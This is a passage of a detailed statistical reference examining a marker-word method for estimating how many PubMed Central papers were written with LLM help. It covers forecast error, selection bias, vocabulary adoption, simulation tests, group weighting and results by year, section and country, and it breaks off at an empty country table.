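The preprint appears to print the formula without squaring the slopes. This must be a mistake, because the second slope is negative and would make the second term negative too. It doesn't seem to have affected the results, because the published standard errors for full papers fit the squared formula better. They are 5 points in 2023, 4 in 2024 and 2 in 2025. If we start from the 2025 figure and allow for the shorter forecasts in the other years, the squared formula gives roughly 5 points for 2023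 and 4 for 2024. The unsquared formula, with its minus sign dropped, gives about 3 for both.

For the 251 words, the second slope is about 2, so an error of one point in the expected frequency moves the estimate by about two points. If the year has 100,000 papers, sampling error contributes only about 0.4 points. The published standard error is 2 points, so nearly all of it must come from the forecast, and counting more papers from 2025 would hardly reduce it.

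In Holzwarth's method, Var[p_human] covers both the uncertainty of the fitted line and the scatter of the yearly or monthly values around it. It doesn't cover the possibility that the true trend would have departed from the fitted line after 2022. Saad and Ting's statement that the method reports no uncertainty for the extension of the trend is therefore not quite accurate.

High estimates are less sensitive to that possibility than low ones. If the marker-free share without LLMs would have been half what the line predicts for December 2025, the estimate would fall from 89% to 78%. For the estimate to fall to 50%, that share would have to be less than a quarter of the prediction. The 2023 estimate of 19% would fall to zero if the marker-free share without LLMs would have been 19% lower than the line predicts.

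### Searching for the best set

A good set of marker words has to be large enough to catch nearly all LLM-assisted papers, but small enough that a reasonable number of human-written papers contain none of its words. Holzwarth and colleagues look for such a set as the abstract study built its rare set, by including every marker word whose frequency in 2024 is below a threshold T.

Starting with the rare words makes sense because they barely reduce the share of human-written abstracts that contain no marker words. "Delves" would have appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 abstracts without LLMs, so adding it to a set barely changes the expected frequency. Adding "these" picks up many LLM-assisted abstracts, but it also removes about a third of the human-written abstracts that were still marker-free, if it occurs independently of the other words.

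The search tries 19 thresholds. Twelve are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale up to 1, and the others fill in the range from 0.03 to 0.7, where the best values tend to lie. For each threshold, Holzwarth and colleagues calculate the corrected bound for 2025 and its standard error, using a forecast based on the yearly figures for 2018 to 2022. They discard that threshold's set if the standard error is above 0.025 or the expected frequency is 0.999 or higher. The highest corrected bound among the remaining sets becomes the estimate for 2025.

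The limit of 0.999 excludes sets that would leave almost no marker-free papers. With 100,000 papers and an expected frequency of 0.999, we would expect 100 marker-free papers. An estimate of 89% would then depend on finding 11 of them, and finding 14 instead would lower it to 86%.

Holzwarth and colleagues repeat the search for each section of the papers and for the full papers, using 2025 data. They apply the resulting thresholds to other years and to single months, which is why some published standard errors exceed 0.025. For example, the December estimate of 89% has a standard error of 0.03.

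The set of 251 words comes from a threshold two steps below the best one for full papers, and those two steps account for the difference between 68% and 77% for 2025. According to the algebra, the bound rises when a larger set catches more LLM-assisted papers. But it would also rise if the forecast for the larger set were too low, and the rise alone isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

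### What taking the maximum does to errors

Every corrected bound in the search contains some error, and the highest is the most likely to have an error that raises it. Picking the maximum therefore tends to give too high a value, even if each bound is right on average. The Korean study makes the same point about its own bounds, which are also maxima.

If five sets had the same true bound and independent errors of 2.5 points each, the highest of the five estimates would be about 3 points too high on average. The real effect is probably smaller, because each set contains all the smaller ones, so their errors tend to rise and fall together, and because sets with bounds far below the top have no chance of being the highest. This error is also in the opposite direction from the one caused by LLM-assisted papers without marker words, which makes every bound too low.

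The limit on the standard error slightly increases the upward bias. When the forecast for a set is too low, the formula gives a corrected bound that is too high and a calculated standard error that is too small. That set is therefore more likely to pass the limit than one whose forecast is too high.

Keeping the 2025 threshold for other periods doesn't remove the problem. December's papers were part of the data used to choose the threshold, and the forecasts for all periods are based on the same five years before ChatGPT. If the forecast for the winning set is too low in 2025, it is probably too low in 2024 as well.

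The Korean study tested for this kind of bias by choosing words in one half of its journals and measuring them in the other. The largest gap for a single word in 2026 was 16.3 points with this split and 16.1 points with all journals used for both steps, so choosing and measuring words in the same journals had not inflated that result. But both halves cover the same years, so a forecast that is wrong for one half is likely to be wrong for the other. A split by journal would therefore be a weak test of Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate, because its uncertainty comes almost entirely from the forecast.

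Years before ChatGPT provide a stronger test, because the correct estimate for them is zero. When the Korean study chose sets of words for such years, it found gaps between −0.8 and 2.9 percentage points. The largest came from forecasting four years ahead with only two years of data. An error of 2.9 points in the expected frequency would matter little for a set of words that few human authors use, but it would move the 68% estimate from the 251 words by about six points.

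## Predicting word use had there been no LLMs

Holzwarth and colleagues calculate the expected frequency in these formulas by fitting a straight line to the five yearly frequencies for 2018 to 2022 and extending it to 2023, 2024 and 2025. For single months, they do the same with the 60 monthly frequencies from January 2018 to December 2022. ChatGPT came out just before December 2022, but authors had finished nearly all of that month's papers by then.

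A trend fitted to five years of data has a steadier slope than the two-year projection used to choose the word list, but the forecast still extends three years past the last data point.

### What the standard error covers

The variance of the forecast has two parts. The preprint gives it in matrix notation, which for a single line amounts to

Var[p_human] = s² × [1/k + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²] + s²

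Here k is the number of points, tᵢ are their dates, t̄ is the middle of the base period and t is the date of the forecast. The scatter of the points around the line, s², is the sum of their squared distances from it divided by k − 2.

The first part is the uncertainty about where the line lies. It increases with distance from 2020, because a small error in the slope adds up over each year the line is extended. The second part accounts for ordinary variation, since the value for a single year or month would fall slightly off even a perfectly placed line.

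With five yearly points, the expression in square brackets is 1.1 for 2023, 1.8 for 2024 and 2.7 for 2025, so nearly three quarters of the variance for 2025 comes from uncertainty in the line's position. With 60 monthly points, the expression is only about 0.26 for December 2025, and four fifths of the variance comes from the scatter of individual months.

*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* reran the monthly regression for "these" on the data Holzwarth and colleagues released. The expected frequency for December 2025 is 33.5%, with a standard error of 0.60 percentage points, which implies that individual months scatter around the fitted line by about half a point. The Korean study also confirms that the released code squares the slopes in the variance formula for the LLM usage share, so the mistake is only in the printed version.

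The standard errors are probably somewhat too small even if the trend is straight. With only five points, the scatter is hard to estimate, and a range of two standard errors either way covers the true value about 86% of the time instead of the usual 95%. The monthly regression has enough points, but its formula treats each month's deviation as independent of the last. If several months in a row lie above the line for the same reason, 60 months contain less information than the formula assumes. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, fitted lines to monthly word frequencies in preprints and used standard errors that allow for such runs of up to six months.

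The standard error also doesn't account for a possible change in the trend after 2022. The points from 2018 to 2022 would be the same even if human word use had been about to rise faster in 2023.

### Trying the forecast on earlier years

The Korean study also tested predictions for single words on years before ChatGPT, using every combination of years its data allowed. Lines fitted to only two years of data were off by at most 1.4 points for any style word one year ahead, but by up to 6.3 points four years ahead. Lines fitted to three years were off by up to 2.5 points three years ahead. These are the largest errors among all style words, so typical errors were smaller.

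The study also ran Holzwarth's estimator on ten such combinations, with a loose rule for selecting words so that there were always some to test. The estimated shares of LLM use ranged from −1.4% to 7.1%. This suggests that a straight-line forecast can produce an estimate of several percentage points when there is no LLM use, but not fifty. The evidence is limited because nine of the ten forecasts extended only one or two years ahead and all ten used Korean abstracts.

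The same abstracts provide another check, because LLM vocabulary reached them late. The share with at least one of the study's 47 marker words rose only from 25.7% in 2018 to 26.5% in 2022. It was 26.6% in 2023, so the old trend still held a year after ChatGPT's release. The share then rose to 30.0% in 2024, 42.4% in 2025 and 60.1% in 2026. A gradual change in human style is unlikely to explain why the share stayed almost flat for six years and then more than doubled in three.

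Holzwarth and colleagues report no test of this kind for English, but they could run one because their filtered collection includes about 408,000 papers from before 2017. For example, they could fit a line to word use from 2012 to 2016 and use it to predict word use in 2019. That prediction would reach three years ahead, the same as from 2022 to 2025, and would avoid the pandemic.

### Words that were already becoming more common

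A steady rise in a word's use before ChatGPT doesn't bias the estimate, because the line continues the rise and the method subtracts it. Ignoring the rise would increase the estimate. Saad and Ting found this for astronomy, where three baselines gave 2025 estimates from 54% to 80%, and the lowest came from continuing the earlier trend. But if a word's use was already rising faster each year, the line would predict too little use, and the estimate would be too high.

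In *Delving Into PubMed Records*, Matsui (2025) tracked 135 terms that 15 earlier studies had linked to LLMs, along with 84 ordinary academic phrases for comparison, in PubMed records from 2000 to 2024. The suspect terms began to increase in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and rose much faster in 2023 and 2024. Matsui concludes that LLMs may have amplified existing trends.

If the increase began in 2020, a line fitted to 2018 through 2022 includes two flat years and is less steep than the recent trend. Suppose a set's frequency is level in 2018 and 2019 and then gains one point a year. The fitted line rises 0.8 points a year, and its forecast for 2025 is 0.8 points below the recent trend. The expected frequency is then too low and the estimate too high, but the error is small unless the words were gaining several points a year or would have kept accelerating.

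Hubarava and Ineichen tested directly whether the trend in marker word use changed pace. They analysed 638,937 abstracts from the preprint servers arXiv and medRxiv with an *interrupted time series*, a regression that fits one line before a chosen date and allows the level and slope to change afterwards. They set the break at November 2022 and found that use of marker words as a group accelerated in all four of their collections. In medRxiv, the closest to PMC in subject, the yearly slope increased by 2.8 times the standard deviation of the monthly values before the break. Use of "across" and "align" also accelerated in every collection.

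This makes it unlikely that the old trend carried on. It doesn't show that the acceleration began in November 2022, because the regression allows only one break and Hubarava and Ineichen chose its date. An acceleration that started in 2020 and continued would also make the second line steeper. Hubarava and Ineichen avoid attributing individual changes to LLMs.

### People who pick up LLM vocabulary

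The mixture equation applies the line's forecast to papers that people write today without an LLM. These people still read LLM prose all the time. If they have picked up its vocabulary, the forecast is too low and the method counts some unaided papers as LLM-assisted.

Speech is a good place to look for ChatGPT's influence on the words people use, because nobody can paste an LLM's words into an unscripted conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since extended to April 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues transcribed podcasts and kept 824,634 episodes that a program had classified as spontaneous. For each word, they built a comparison curve from words that ChatGPT doesn't favour and whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT. The estimated effect of ChatGPT is the gap between the word's use and its comparison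 curve after November 2022.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above its comparison curve 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, and the median peak was about 50% above the curve. The effect was weaker further down the list, and the average change in slope for the top tenth of words was less than half that for the top hundredth. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate increase in LLM-associated words in unscripted speech, though smaller than in writing.

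Yakura and colleagues then showed in an experiment that people can pick up words this way. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 3% had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The experiment used words that everyone already knew, and it measured the effect only minutes later, so it provides little evidence about how long such habits last.

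For rare words, human imitation is far too weak to explain what happened in papers. An increase of 44% means that a word is 1.44 times as common as expected, while Kobak and colleagues found "delves" in 28 times as many abstracts as projected. "Underscore" even became less common in the science and technology podcasts, although Kousha and Thelwall found that its share of biomedical papers rose about tenfold. (In technology podcasts, some of those mentions may refer to the character in file names.)

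The comparison is less reassuring for ordinary words such as "these" and "potential", which a large set of marker words depends on heavily. Their use in papers rose by far less than 28-fold, so an increase of 20% or 30% among authors writing without LLMs would account for a sizeable part of the rise. Speech data can't show whether that increase happened, because people don't talk the way they write papers.

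The Korean word for "structural" appeared in 15.1% of the Korean abstracts in 2026, against an expected 2.5%. But none of the five LLMs in the study used it in more than 6% of the abstracts they wrote, edited or translated. The increase may come from tools the study didn't test, or Korean academics may have adopted the word themselves.

Other findings from the study suggest that LLMs are directly involved in most of the change. In 2019, abstracts with one of five rising words were about as likely as others to contain "take a look at", a plain expression that has since declined. In 2026, 7.3% of abstracts with a rising word contained it, compared with 12.7% of the rest. We would expect this difference if something rewrites whole abstracts in a new style. It is harder to explain if authors pick up words one at a time, although an author who had adopted the entire style could produce the same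 pattern. Marker words also change from one generation of LLMs to the next, which suggests direct involvement because human imitation alone would have to follow each change of model very quickly.

### Authors who avoid the famous words

Publicity can make a marker word less common. Saad and Ting cite work by Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta showing that "delve" declined in papers after it became notorious in early 2024, while less well-known words kept rising. Pesquisa FAPESP's *The extent to which artificial intelligence is used in biomedical research articles* (2025) reports that "advancement" and similar words began to decline in late 2024, possibly because authors told LLMs to avoid them. Hubarava and Ineichen found that the use of "delve" and "insight" in preprints rose and then fell.

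Some authors use LLMs but remove the marker words or ask for text without them. Their papers are less likely to contain a marker word, so p_LLM is further below 1 and the estimate is too low. Other authors write without LLMs but avoid marker words so that nobody suspects them of using one. Unaided papers then contain fewer marker words than the line predicts, which also makes the estimate too low.

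Podcast speakers also seem to have avoided "delve". Its use eventually fell to 15% below its comparison curve in science and technology podcasts, and to 35% below in a sample of podcasts on all subjects. But words as rare as "delve" barely affect the expected frequency of a large set of marker words, and an author who deletes them will probably still leave a more ordinary marker word somewhere in a full paper. Avoidance therefore matters more for abstracts, which are shorter.

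It may matter more in future. Saad and Ting estimate that LLM-assisted astronomy papers used marker words at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times by 2026. Newer LLMs and more careful editing could both contribute to this decline.

Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge adoption and avoidance as limitations, and say it is unclear which is stronger. They believe any effects of changing human vocabulary are "smaller and slower" than those of direct editing by LLMs, and cite as support the broad agreement between their estimates and surveys in which researchers report their own LLM use. They also note that other methods based on word frequencies have the same problem.

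The podcasts support the claim that the effect is smaller, at least for the words that LLMs favour most. They give less support to the claim that it is slower, because the effect on speech was measurable within about a year of ChatGPT's release and, for "delve", peaked in mid-2024. By 2025, scientists had been reading LLM-assisted papers for more than two years.

### Changes in who publishes

Some authors used marker words more often than others before LLMs, so the expected frequency also depends on who is publishing. In 2022, 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one of the fixed set of 251 words, compared with 79% of papers from other countries. The English-speaking countries account for about 32% of the papers with a known country. If their share changes at a steady pace, the line already includes the effect, but a sudden change after 2022 would make its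 prediction inaccurate.

LLMs themselves could cause such a change. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025) found that researchers who adopted LLMs posted many more papers afterwards in all three preprint repositories it examined. If the extra papers come mostly from countries where English is a second language, the collection shifts towards authors who would have used fewer marker words on their own. The predicted use of marker words without LLMs would then be too high, which would make the estimate of LLM-assisted writing too low.

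If the English-speaking countries' share fell by 10 points more than the earlier trend implied, the expected frequency would be about 1.3 points lower than the line predicts, and the estimate of 68% for these words would rise to about 70%. A shift of the same size in the other direction would reduce it to about 65%. Both errors are small, given how abrupt a 10-point change in the mix of countries would be.

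New journals can have a similar effect if their authors write differently. The Korean study therefore used only journals with papers both before and after ChatGPT. Giving every journal equal weight changed the rising words' excess over their trend by less than 11%. Holzwarth and colleagues use whatever journals are in the archive each year, so they can't separate a change in journals from a change in writing.

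### How far a wrong forecast would move the estimate

The preprint doesn't show how its estimates would change with a different forecast, but readers can calculate this from the formula and the published frequencies. The figures below use the observed 2025 frequency of the 251 words, 95%, and vary only the expected frequency.

| Expected frequency | Expected marker-free share | Estimated LLM usage share |
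|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 75% |
| 84% (the line's forecast) | 16% | 68% |
| 87% | 13% | 62% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 92% | 8% | 38% |
| 95% | 5% | 0% |

If the forecast should have been 90% rather than 84%, the estimate would fall from 68% to 50%. That six-point error would be large compared with the earlier trend. The observed frequency was 83% in 2022, so the line predicts a rise of only about a point by 2025, though this is uncertain by a point or two because the published figures are rounded. To reach 90% without LLMs, the frequency would have had to rise seven points in three years.

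Estimates from larger word sets are even more sensitive to errors in the expected frequency. When the Korean study applied the estimator to its own 2026 data, the set that gave the highest estimate had an expected frequency of 94%, and each percentage point of error in that frequency moved the estimate by 3.1 points. For a smaller set with an expected frequency of 69.5%, the same error moved the estimate by 0.9 points.

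The December estimate of 89% has more room for error, since halving the expected marker-free share lowers it only to 78%.

A small rise in word use might halve the share of marker-free papers, since a paper is marker-free only if it avoids every word in the set. Suppose 95% of unaided papers are expected to contain at least one marker word, and the words turn up independently of one another and at the same rate in every unaided paper. If unaided authors used each word 23% more often, the marker-free share would drop from 5% to 2.5%. If they used each word 50% more often, which is about the median peak increase that Yakura and colleagues found in speech for words ChatGPT uses unusually often, the share would drop to 1.1% and the estimate would fall from 89% to about 51%.

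This is close to a worst case because it applies the increase for the most strongly favoured words to the whole set, including "these", and assumes that every unaided author is equally likely to use the words. In reality, some authors rarely use them and would often still write papers with no marker words after a 50% increase. If the number of marker words per paper varies as widely as in a geometric distribution, where many papers have few and some have very many, the same increase lowers the estimate only to 84%.

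## The simulation test, and papers that differ from one another

Nobody knows the true share of LLM-assisted papers in PMC, so the estimate can't be checked against it. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore tested their estimator on simulated texts, for which they set the share themselves.

### A collection with a known answer

Each simulated text is a row of 500 ones and zeros that record whether each of 500 imaginary marker words occurs in it. Holzwarth and colleagues generated 100,000 texts for the period before LLMs and another 100,000 for the period after. Each set is about as large as one year of papers in their collection.

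They drew each word's frequency in human texts at random from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 0.02. The average frequency is 4%, and about four fifths of the words have a frequency between 1% and 8%. To get a word's frequency in LLM-assisted texts, they multiplied its human frequency by a random factor between 1.5 and 6, averaging 3.75, and drew the factor again if the result reached 100%.

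All the earlier texts used the human frequencies. Among the later texts, a chosen share used the LLM frequencies and the rest used the human ones. Holzwarth and colleagues then ran the search over word sets described above and compared the highest corrected bound with the chosen share. They repeated this for shares from 0 to 1, and the error was below 0.02 every time.

The method works so well in the simulation because nearly every LLM-assisted text contains a marker word. The simulation's settings imply that about 130 of the 500 words have a human frequency below 2%, and that roughly 20% of human texts contain none of these words, compared with only about 0.2% of LLM-assisted texts. The corrected bound therefore comes to about 99% of the true share.

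The plain frequency gap greatly underestimates the share of assisted texts in the same sample, because many human texts also contain marker words. The gap is largest for a set of marker words that appears in about 38% of human texts and 84% of assisted ones. With that set, the gap is 46 points when the true share is 100%, and it would be about 37 points if the true share were 80%.

### What the simulation takes for granted

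The simulation tests the division by the expected marker-free share and the search for the best set. It doesn't test the forecast, because Holzwarth and colleagues used the word frequencies in the earlier texts directly as the expected frequencies. Human vocabulary doesn't change between the two batches, so the only error comes from counting a finite number of texts. For a set that appears in 84% of human texts, that error is about 0.1 percentage points. By comparison, the forecast for the 251 real words has a standard error of about one percentage point, judging by the published error of the final estimate.

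An error of one percentage point in the expected frequency would make the simulated result inaccurate in many cases. At an expected frequency of 84%, this error would move the estimate by about 6 points if nobody used LLMs and by about 3 points if half the texts were LLM-assisted.

The simulated words also make the share easier to estimate than real words do. The 200 rarest words in the simulation would turn up about three times in an average human text, and would be enough to recover almost the whole share. Holzwarth and colleagues tried the 200 rarest real marker words on abstracts from December 2025 and got a corrected bound of only 11%, compared with their final estimate of 68%. Most of those words are so rare that an LLM-assisted abstract usually contains none of them. The estimator therefore has to rely on common words such as "these", and the simulation has practically no words that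 common.

The simulation also simplifies by treating the words as independent of one another, so a human text that contains "crucial" is no more likely than any other to contain "notably". In reality, an author who likes one of these words probably likes others.

*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* provides evidence that such habits existed before ChatGPT by comparing Korean and English abstracts, since most of its articles have both. In 2022, 38% of articles with a marker word in the English abstract also had one in the Korean abstract, compared with 25% of the other articles. The study attributes this to authors and journals that favour an elaborate style in both languages. Saad and Ting also modelled the number of marker words per astronomy paper with a negative binomial distribution, which allows for more papers with very many or very few marker words than there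 would be if the words occurred independently.

The accuracy of the simulated result depends on independence, although the formula for the corrected bound doesn't require it. The table below shows how much of the true share the corrected bound recovers under different conditions, for a set of words that are all absent from 17% of human texts. "Clustered" means that the number of marker words per text follows a geometric distribution, the example of wide variation used in the discussion of wrong forecasts.

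| How much more often LLMs use the words | Pattern of words | LLM-assisted texts with no marker word | Part of the true share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 times | Independent | 0.1% | 99% |
| 3.75 times | Clustered | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 times | Independent | 7% | 59% |
| 1.5 times | Clustered | 12% | 29% |

When the marker words are clustered, adding more of them hardly raises the bound. If LLMs use the words at 3.75 times the human rate, the bound cannot exceed 73% of the true share, however large the set. The published estimates of 77% and 89% are above that ceiling, so if the forecasts are right, real papers must be less clustered than this or LLMs must favour the words more strongly. Clustering makes the estimate too low, so it is no reason to doubt that LLM use is widespread.

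The simulation also treats every LLM-assisted text alike, although some authors ask for a full draft and others for a grammar check. When the Korean study had LLMs write abstracts of normal length from titles, 61% to 70% of the results contained at least one of its 47 marker words. The share was 40% to 48% when the LLMs rewrote existing abstracts as if they were rough drafts, and 26% to 35% when they only polished the abstracts, compared with 24% before polishing. Polishing often removed marker words as well as adding them.

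These were short Korean texts and a few prompts, and a full English paper gives an LLM more chances to leave a marker word. But light editing seems to be common. Saad and Ting read statements by astronomers who disclosed using an LLM, and almost all said they used it for grammar, clarity or language editing. If half of all assisted papers carried a strong trace and the other half none, the estimate would be only about half the true share.

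The Korean study suggests that picking the best set can also cause a larger error than the simulation shows. The study split its journals into two halves and applied the estimator to one of them. When it chose the threshold on that same half, as Holzwarth and colleagues do with their whole collection, the estimates were 48.6% for 2025 and 81.1% for 2026. When it chose the threshold on the other half, the estimates were 41.9% and 72.1%. Some of this gap may come from differences between the two halves. Each half also had only 16,000 to 20,000 abstracts a year, far fewer than the 100,000 texts in the simulation, so we expect a smaller effect in PMC.

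A more realistic test would start from real papers. Saad and Ting did this for their own estimator, which counts how often marker words occur. They took astronomy papers from before 2020, labelled a known share as assisted, and redrew the marker counts at a higher rate for those papers. This preserved the papers' real lengths and subjects and the uneven spread of marker words. When assisted papers had at least 2.5 times the normal rate of marker words, the estimator recovered the share to within two or three percentage points. But this test also used the true background rate, so it couldn't reveal a bad forecast of that rate either.

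### When some authors use fewer marker words than others

Clustering and light editing make the estimate too low. Differences between groups of human authors can make it too high.

In the simulation, every human text has the same chance of containing a given word. Real papers differ by country, as the forecast section described, and by subject. Saad and Ting let the normal rate of marker words vary between eight branches of astronomy, and found that LLM use in 2025 ranged from 44% of papers on instruments to 65% of those on cosmology. Kousha and Thelwall acknowledge in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* that some of the words they tracked may be naturally more common in particular disciplines.

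Suppose a collection contains 100 papers from each of two groups. Without LLMs, we would expect 2 marker-free papers from the first group and 30 from the second. Now everyone in the second group uses an LLM, which puts a marker word in every paper, and nobody in the first group does. The collection has 2 marker-free papers instead of the expected 32, so the corrected bound is 1 − 2/32, or 94%, even though only half the papers are LLM-assisted.

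The estimate depends on papers that would have contained no marker word without an LLM. All 30 such papers in the second group changed, so they dominate the result. The first group had only 2, and its other 98 papers would contain a marker word whether or not an LLM had worked on them. Likewise, the grocer can't learn anything about the app from customers who would have bought coriander anyway.

The general rule follows from the formula for the corrected bound in a few lines. (The derivation is this reference's own.) For each group *i*, let

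- wᵢ be its share of all papers,
- hᵢ be its expected marker-free share,
- mᵢ be its observed marker-free share, and
- bᵢ = 1 − mᵢ/hᵢ be its own corrected bound.

The last definition gives mᵢ = hᵢ(1 − bᵢ). The marker-free share of the whole collection is the sum of wᵢmᵢ over the groups, and the expected one is the sum of wᵢhᵢ. The pooled estimate is therefore

pooled estimate = 1 − Σwᵢmᵢ / Σwᵢhᵢ = Σwᵢhᵢbᵢ / Σwᵢhᵢ

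This is an average of the group estimates that weights each group by wᵢhᵢ, the number of marker-free papers expected from it, rather than by wᵢ, its number of papers. So groups that used few marker words before LLMs get more weight than their size warrants.

The difference between the two averages is

pooled estimate − average by number of papers = Cov(h, b) / h̄

where h̄ is the average expected marker-free share and Cov(h, b) is the covariance, which is positive if groups with a high marker-free share also tend to have high estimates. If LLM use is unrelated to how many marker words a group used before, the covariance is zero and the weighting does no harm. If the authors who used few marker words are also the keenest users of LLMs, the pooled estimate is too high. The corrected bound is then no longer strictly a lower bound on the LLM usage share.

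The original algebra didn't account for this because it used the same expected frequency for LLM users and everyone else. The plain gap doesn't need that assumption. Each LLM-assisted paper, whoever wrote it, can add at most one to the count of papers with a marker word, so the gap can't exceed the share of assisted papers if the forecast is right. In the two-group example, the gap is 15 points, below the true share of 50%.

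Epidemiologists have the same problem with the *standardized mortality ratio*, which divides a hospital's observed deaths by the number expected for its patients. Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021), in *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*, prove that the ratio depends on the mix of patients, even though it is meant to adjust for that mix. Two hospitals with identical death rates in every group of patients can have different ratios. The corrected bound is one minus a ratio of this kind, with marker-free papers in place of deaths, so it could change from year to year because the mix of authors changed, even if no group used LLMs more than before.

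### Checking the weights against the country figures

The preprint's country figures allow a check because they use the same 251 words for every country. Holzwarth and colleagues put Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in one group and all other countries in another. The table below gives the shares of papers, calculated from their figures.

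| | Mainly native English-speaking countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, 2017 to 2025 | 333,161 | 719,959 |
| Share of papers | 32% | 68% |
| Papers with none of the 251 words, 2022 | 8% | 21% |
| Share of all marker-free papers, 2022 | 15% | 85% |
| Estimated LLM usage share, 2025 | 37% | 72% |

Weighting the last row by number of papers gives 61%. Weighting it by marker-free papers gives 67%, close to the published pooled estimate of 68%. The English-speaking countries supply almost a third of the papers but get only about 15% of the weight in the result.

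The figures are rounded to whole percentages, which could explain the remaining point. The paper counts cover all nine years, although only the 2025 mix matters for the 2025 estimate. If other countries supplied 75% of the papers in 2025, the average weighted by number of papers would be 63% and the average weighted by marker-free papers would be 68%. The two groups also include only papers with a known country, about 88% of those from 2017 to 2025, while the pooled estimate covers all papers from those years. The preprint states that the country was available for 80.2% of papers, which may refer to the larger collection that includes earlier years. The two averages still differ by about 5 to 7 points after accounting for these issues.

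The difference is larger when the papers are divided more finely. For the 20 countries with the most papers, the average estimate is 57% when weighted by number of papers and 66% when weighted by number of marker-free papers. China affects the difference most, because it has many papers, few marker words before LLMs and a high estimate. Japan is an exception, since its papers had even fewer marker words before LLMs but its estimate is a fairly moderate 55%. Several country estimates are imprecise, so the 9-point difference is only approximate.

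The calculation also can't account for differences between authors within a country, and country is only a rough proxy for language. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) points out that a scholar working in the United States may have learned English later in life, and that native speakers may be better at removing an LLM's unusual wording.

If native speakers do remove more of the LLM's wording, the estimate of 37% for their countries is too low. It may be too low even without such editing, because we would expect only about 6% of papers from these countries to lack all 251 words in 2025, so a few LLM-assisted papers without a marker word reduce the estimate a lot. If 2% of assisted papers in both groups contained none of the words, the true shares would be about 54% for these countries and 81% for the others. The average weighted by number of papers would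 then be 73%, which is above the pooled estimate of 68%. With 1% instead of 2%, the average would be 66%. Whether the pooled estimate from these words is too high or too low therefore depends on whether the share of assisted papers without them is closer to 1% or 2%, which nobody has measured.

The possible overstatement is smaller at the high level of LLM use estimated for December 2025, because no group can exceed 100%. For example, with invented shares of 60% in the English-speaking countries and 94% elsewhere, the 15% and 85% weights from the table would produce a pooled estimate of 89%, while the average by number of papers would be 83%. The lowest average compatible with 89% under these weights is 77%, which would occur if 27% of papers from the English-speaking countries and all papers from the other countries were LLM-assisted. However, the December estimate uses a larger set of words,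 and its weights are probably more uneven.

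## The estimates by year, section and country

Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates for full papers rise steeply over three years:

| Papers dated | LLM usage share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 19% | 5 points |
| 2024 | 52% | 4 points |
| 2025 | 77% | 2 points |
| December 2025 | 89% | 3 points |

Wang reports that Kobak at first suspected a mistake but now attributes the jump from the older estimate of 13.5% for 2024 abstracts mainly to the more sensitive method.

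The estimate for 2023 has the largest error relative to its size, with a range of 9% to 29% at two standard errors either way. A low estimate makes sense for that year, because authors had finished many of its papers before ChatGPT came out or soon afterwards. The increases after 2023 are far larger than the standard errors.

The estimate for December 2025 is 89%, 12 points above the 77% for the whole year, because LLM use was still growing. The 77% covers papers published from January to December, so it roughly matches the share in the middle of 2025, just as the 52% for 2024 roughly matches the share in the middle of that year. The share therefore rose by about 25 points in a year. At that pace, it would have risen another 11 or 12 points by mid-December, to 88% or 89%, so the December estimate fits the trend. The pace can't have lasted much longer, because the share would have reached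 100% by the early summer of 2026.

For a paper picked at random from all those published in 2025, the relevant figure is 77%.

### Sections

Holzwarth and colleagues also ran the estimator on each part of the papers separately. These are the results for December 2025:

| Part of the paper | LLM usage share | Median length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 248 |
| Introduction | 63% | 595 |
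| Methods | 54% | 1,270 |
| Results | 58% | 1,852 |
| Discussion | 78% | 1,179 |
| Full paper, without the abstract | 89% | 5,156 |

The standard errors for the separate parts are probably similar to those for full papers, because the team used the same 2.5-point limit when choosing each word set on the 2025 data.

The true share for full papers has to be at least as high as the share for any of the four sections. If an LLM edited only the Discussion, the paper counts as unassisted in the rows for the other three sections but as assisted in the last row. So if 78% of Discussions are LLM-assisted, at least 78% of papers are too. (The abstract isn't part of the full paper, so the rule doesn't strictly apply to it.)

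How far the full-paper share exceeds 78% depends on whether the same authors use LLMs in every section. If every paper with LLM text anywhere also had some in the Discussion, the share would be exactly 78%. If LLM use in each section were independent of use in the others, less than 2% of papers (0.37 × 0.46 × 0.42 × 0.22) would have no LLM text, and 98% would be LLM-assisted. The estimate of 89% lies between these two figures, as we would expect if authors who use an LLM for one section tend to use it for others.

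The four section shares add up to 253%. If all the figures are right, every 89 LLM-assisted papers contain 253 LLM-assisted sections, an average of nearly three of the four sections per paper. The real average may be higher, because estimates for shorter texts are more likely to be too low.

Methods sections have the lowest share even though they are slightly longer than Discussions. In passages of equal length the difference is wider, with 32% for Methods and 68% for Discussions. Some of the difference may arise because the word list comes from abstracts. Methods sections also consist largely of standard descriptions that authors can reuse from earlier papers, so there is presumably less for an LLM to do.

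Kobak told reporters that LLM involvement in Results sections is concerning because LLMs tend to invent data. Wang also quotes Kobak as warning that LLMs could distort the prevailing view of a field in Introductions. These estimates don't measure either problem. A paper counts towards the 58% even if an LLM only corrected the grammar of its Results section.

### Countries

To compare countries, Holzwarth and colleagues assigned each paper to the country of its first author's first affiliation and used the fixed set of 251 marker words. The table covers the 20 countries with the most papers. The frequencies are the shares of full papers that contain at least one of these words.

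| Country | Frequency, 2022 | Frequency, 2025 | LLM usage share, 2025 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
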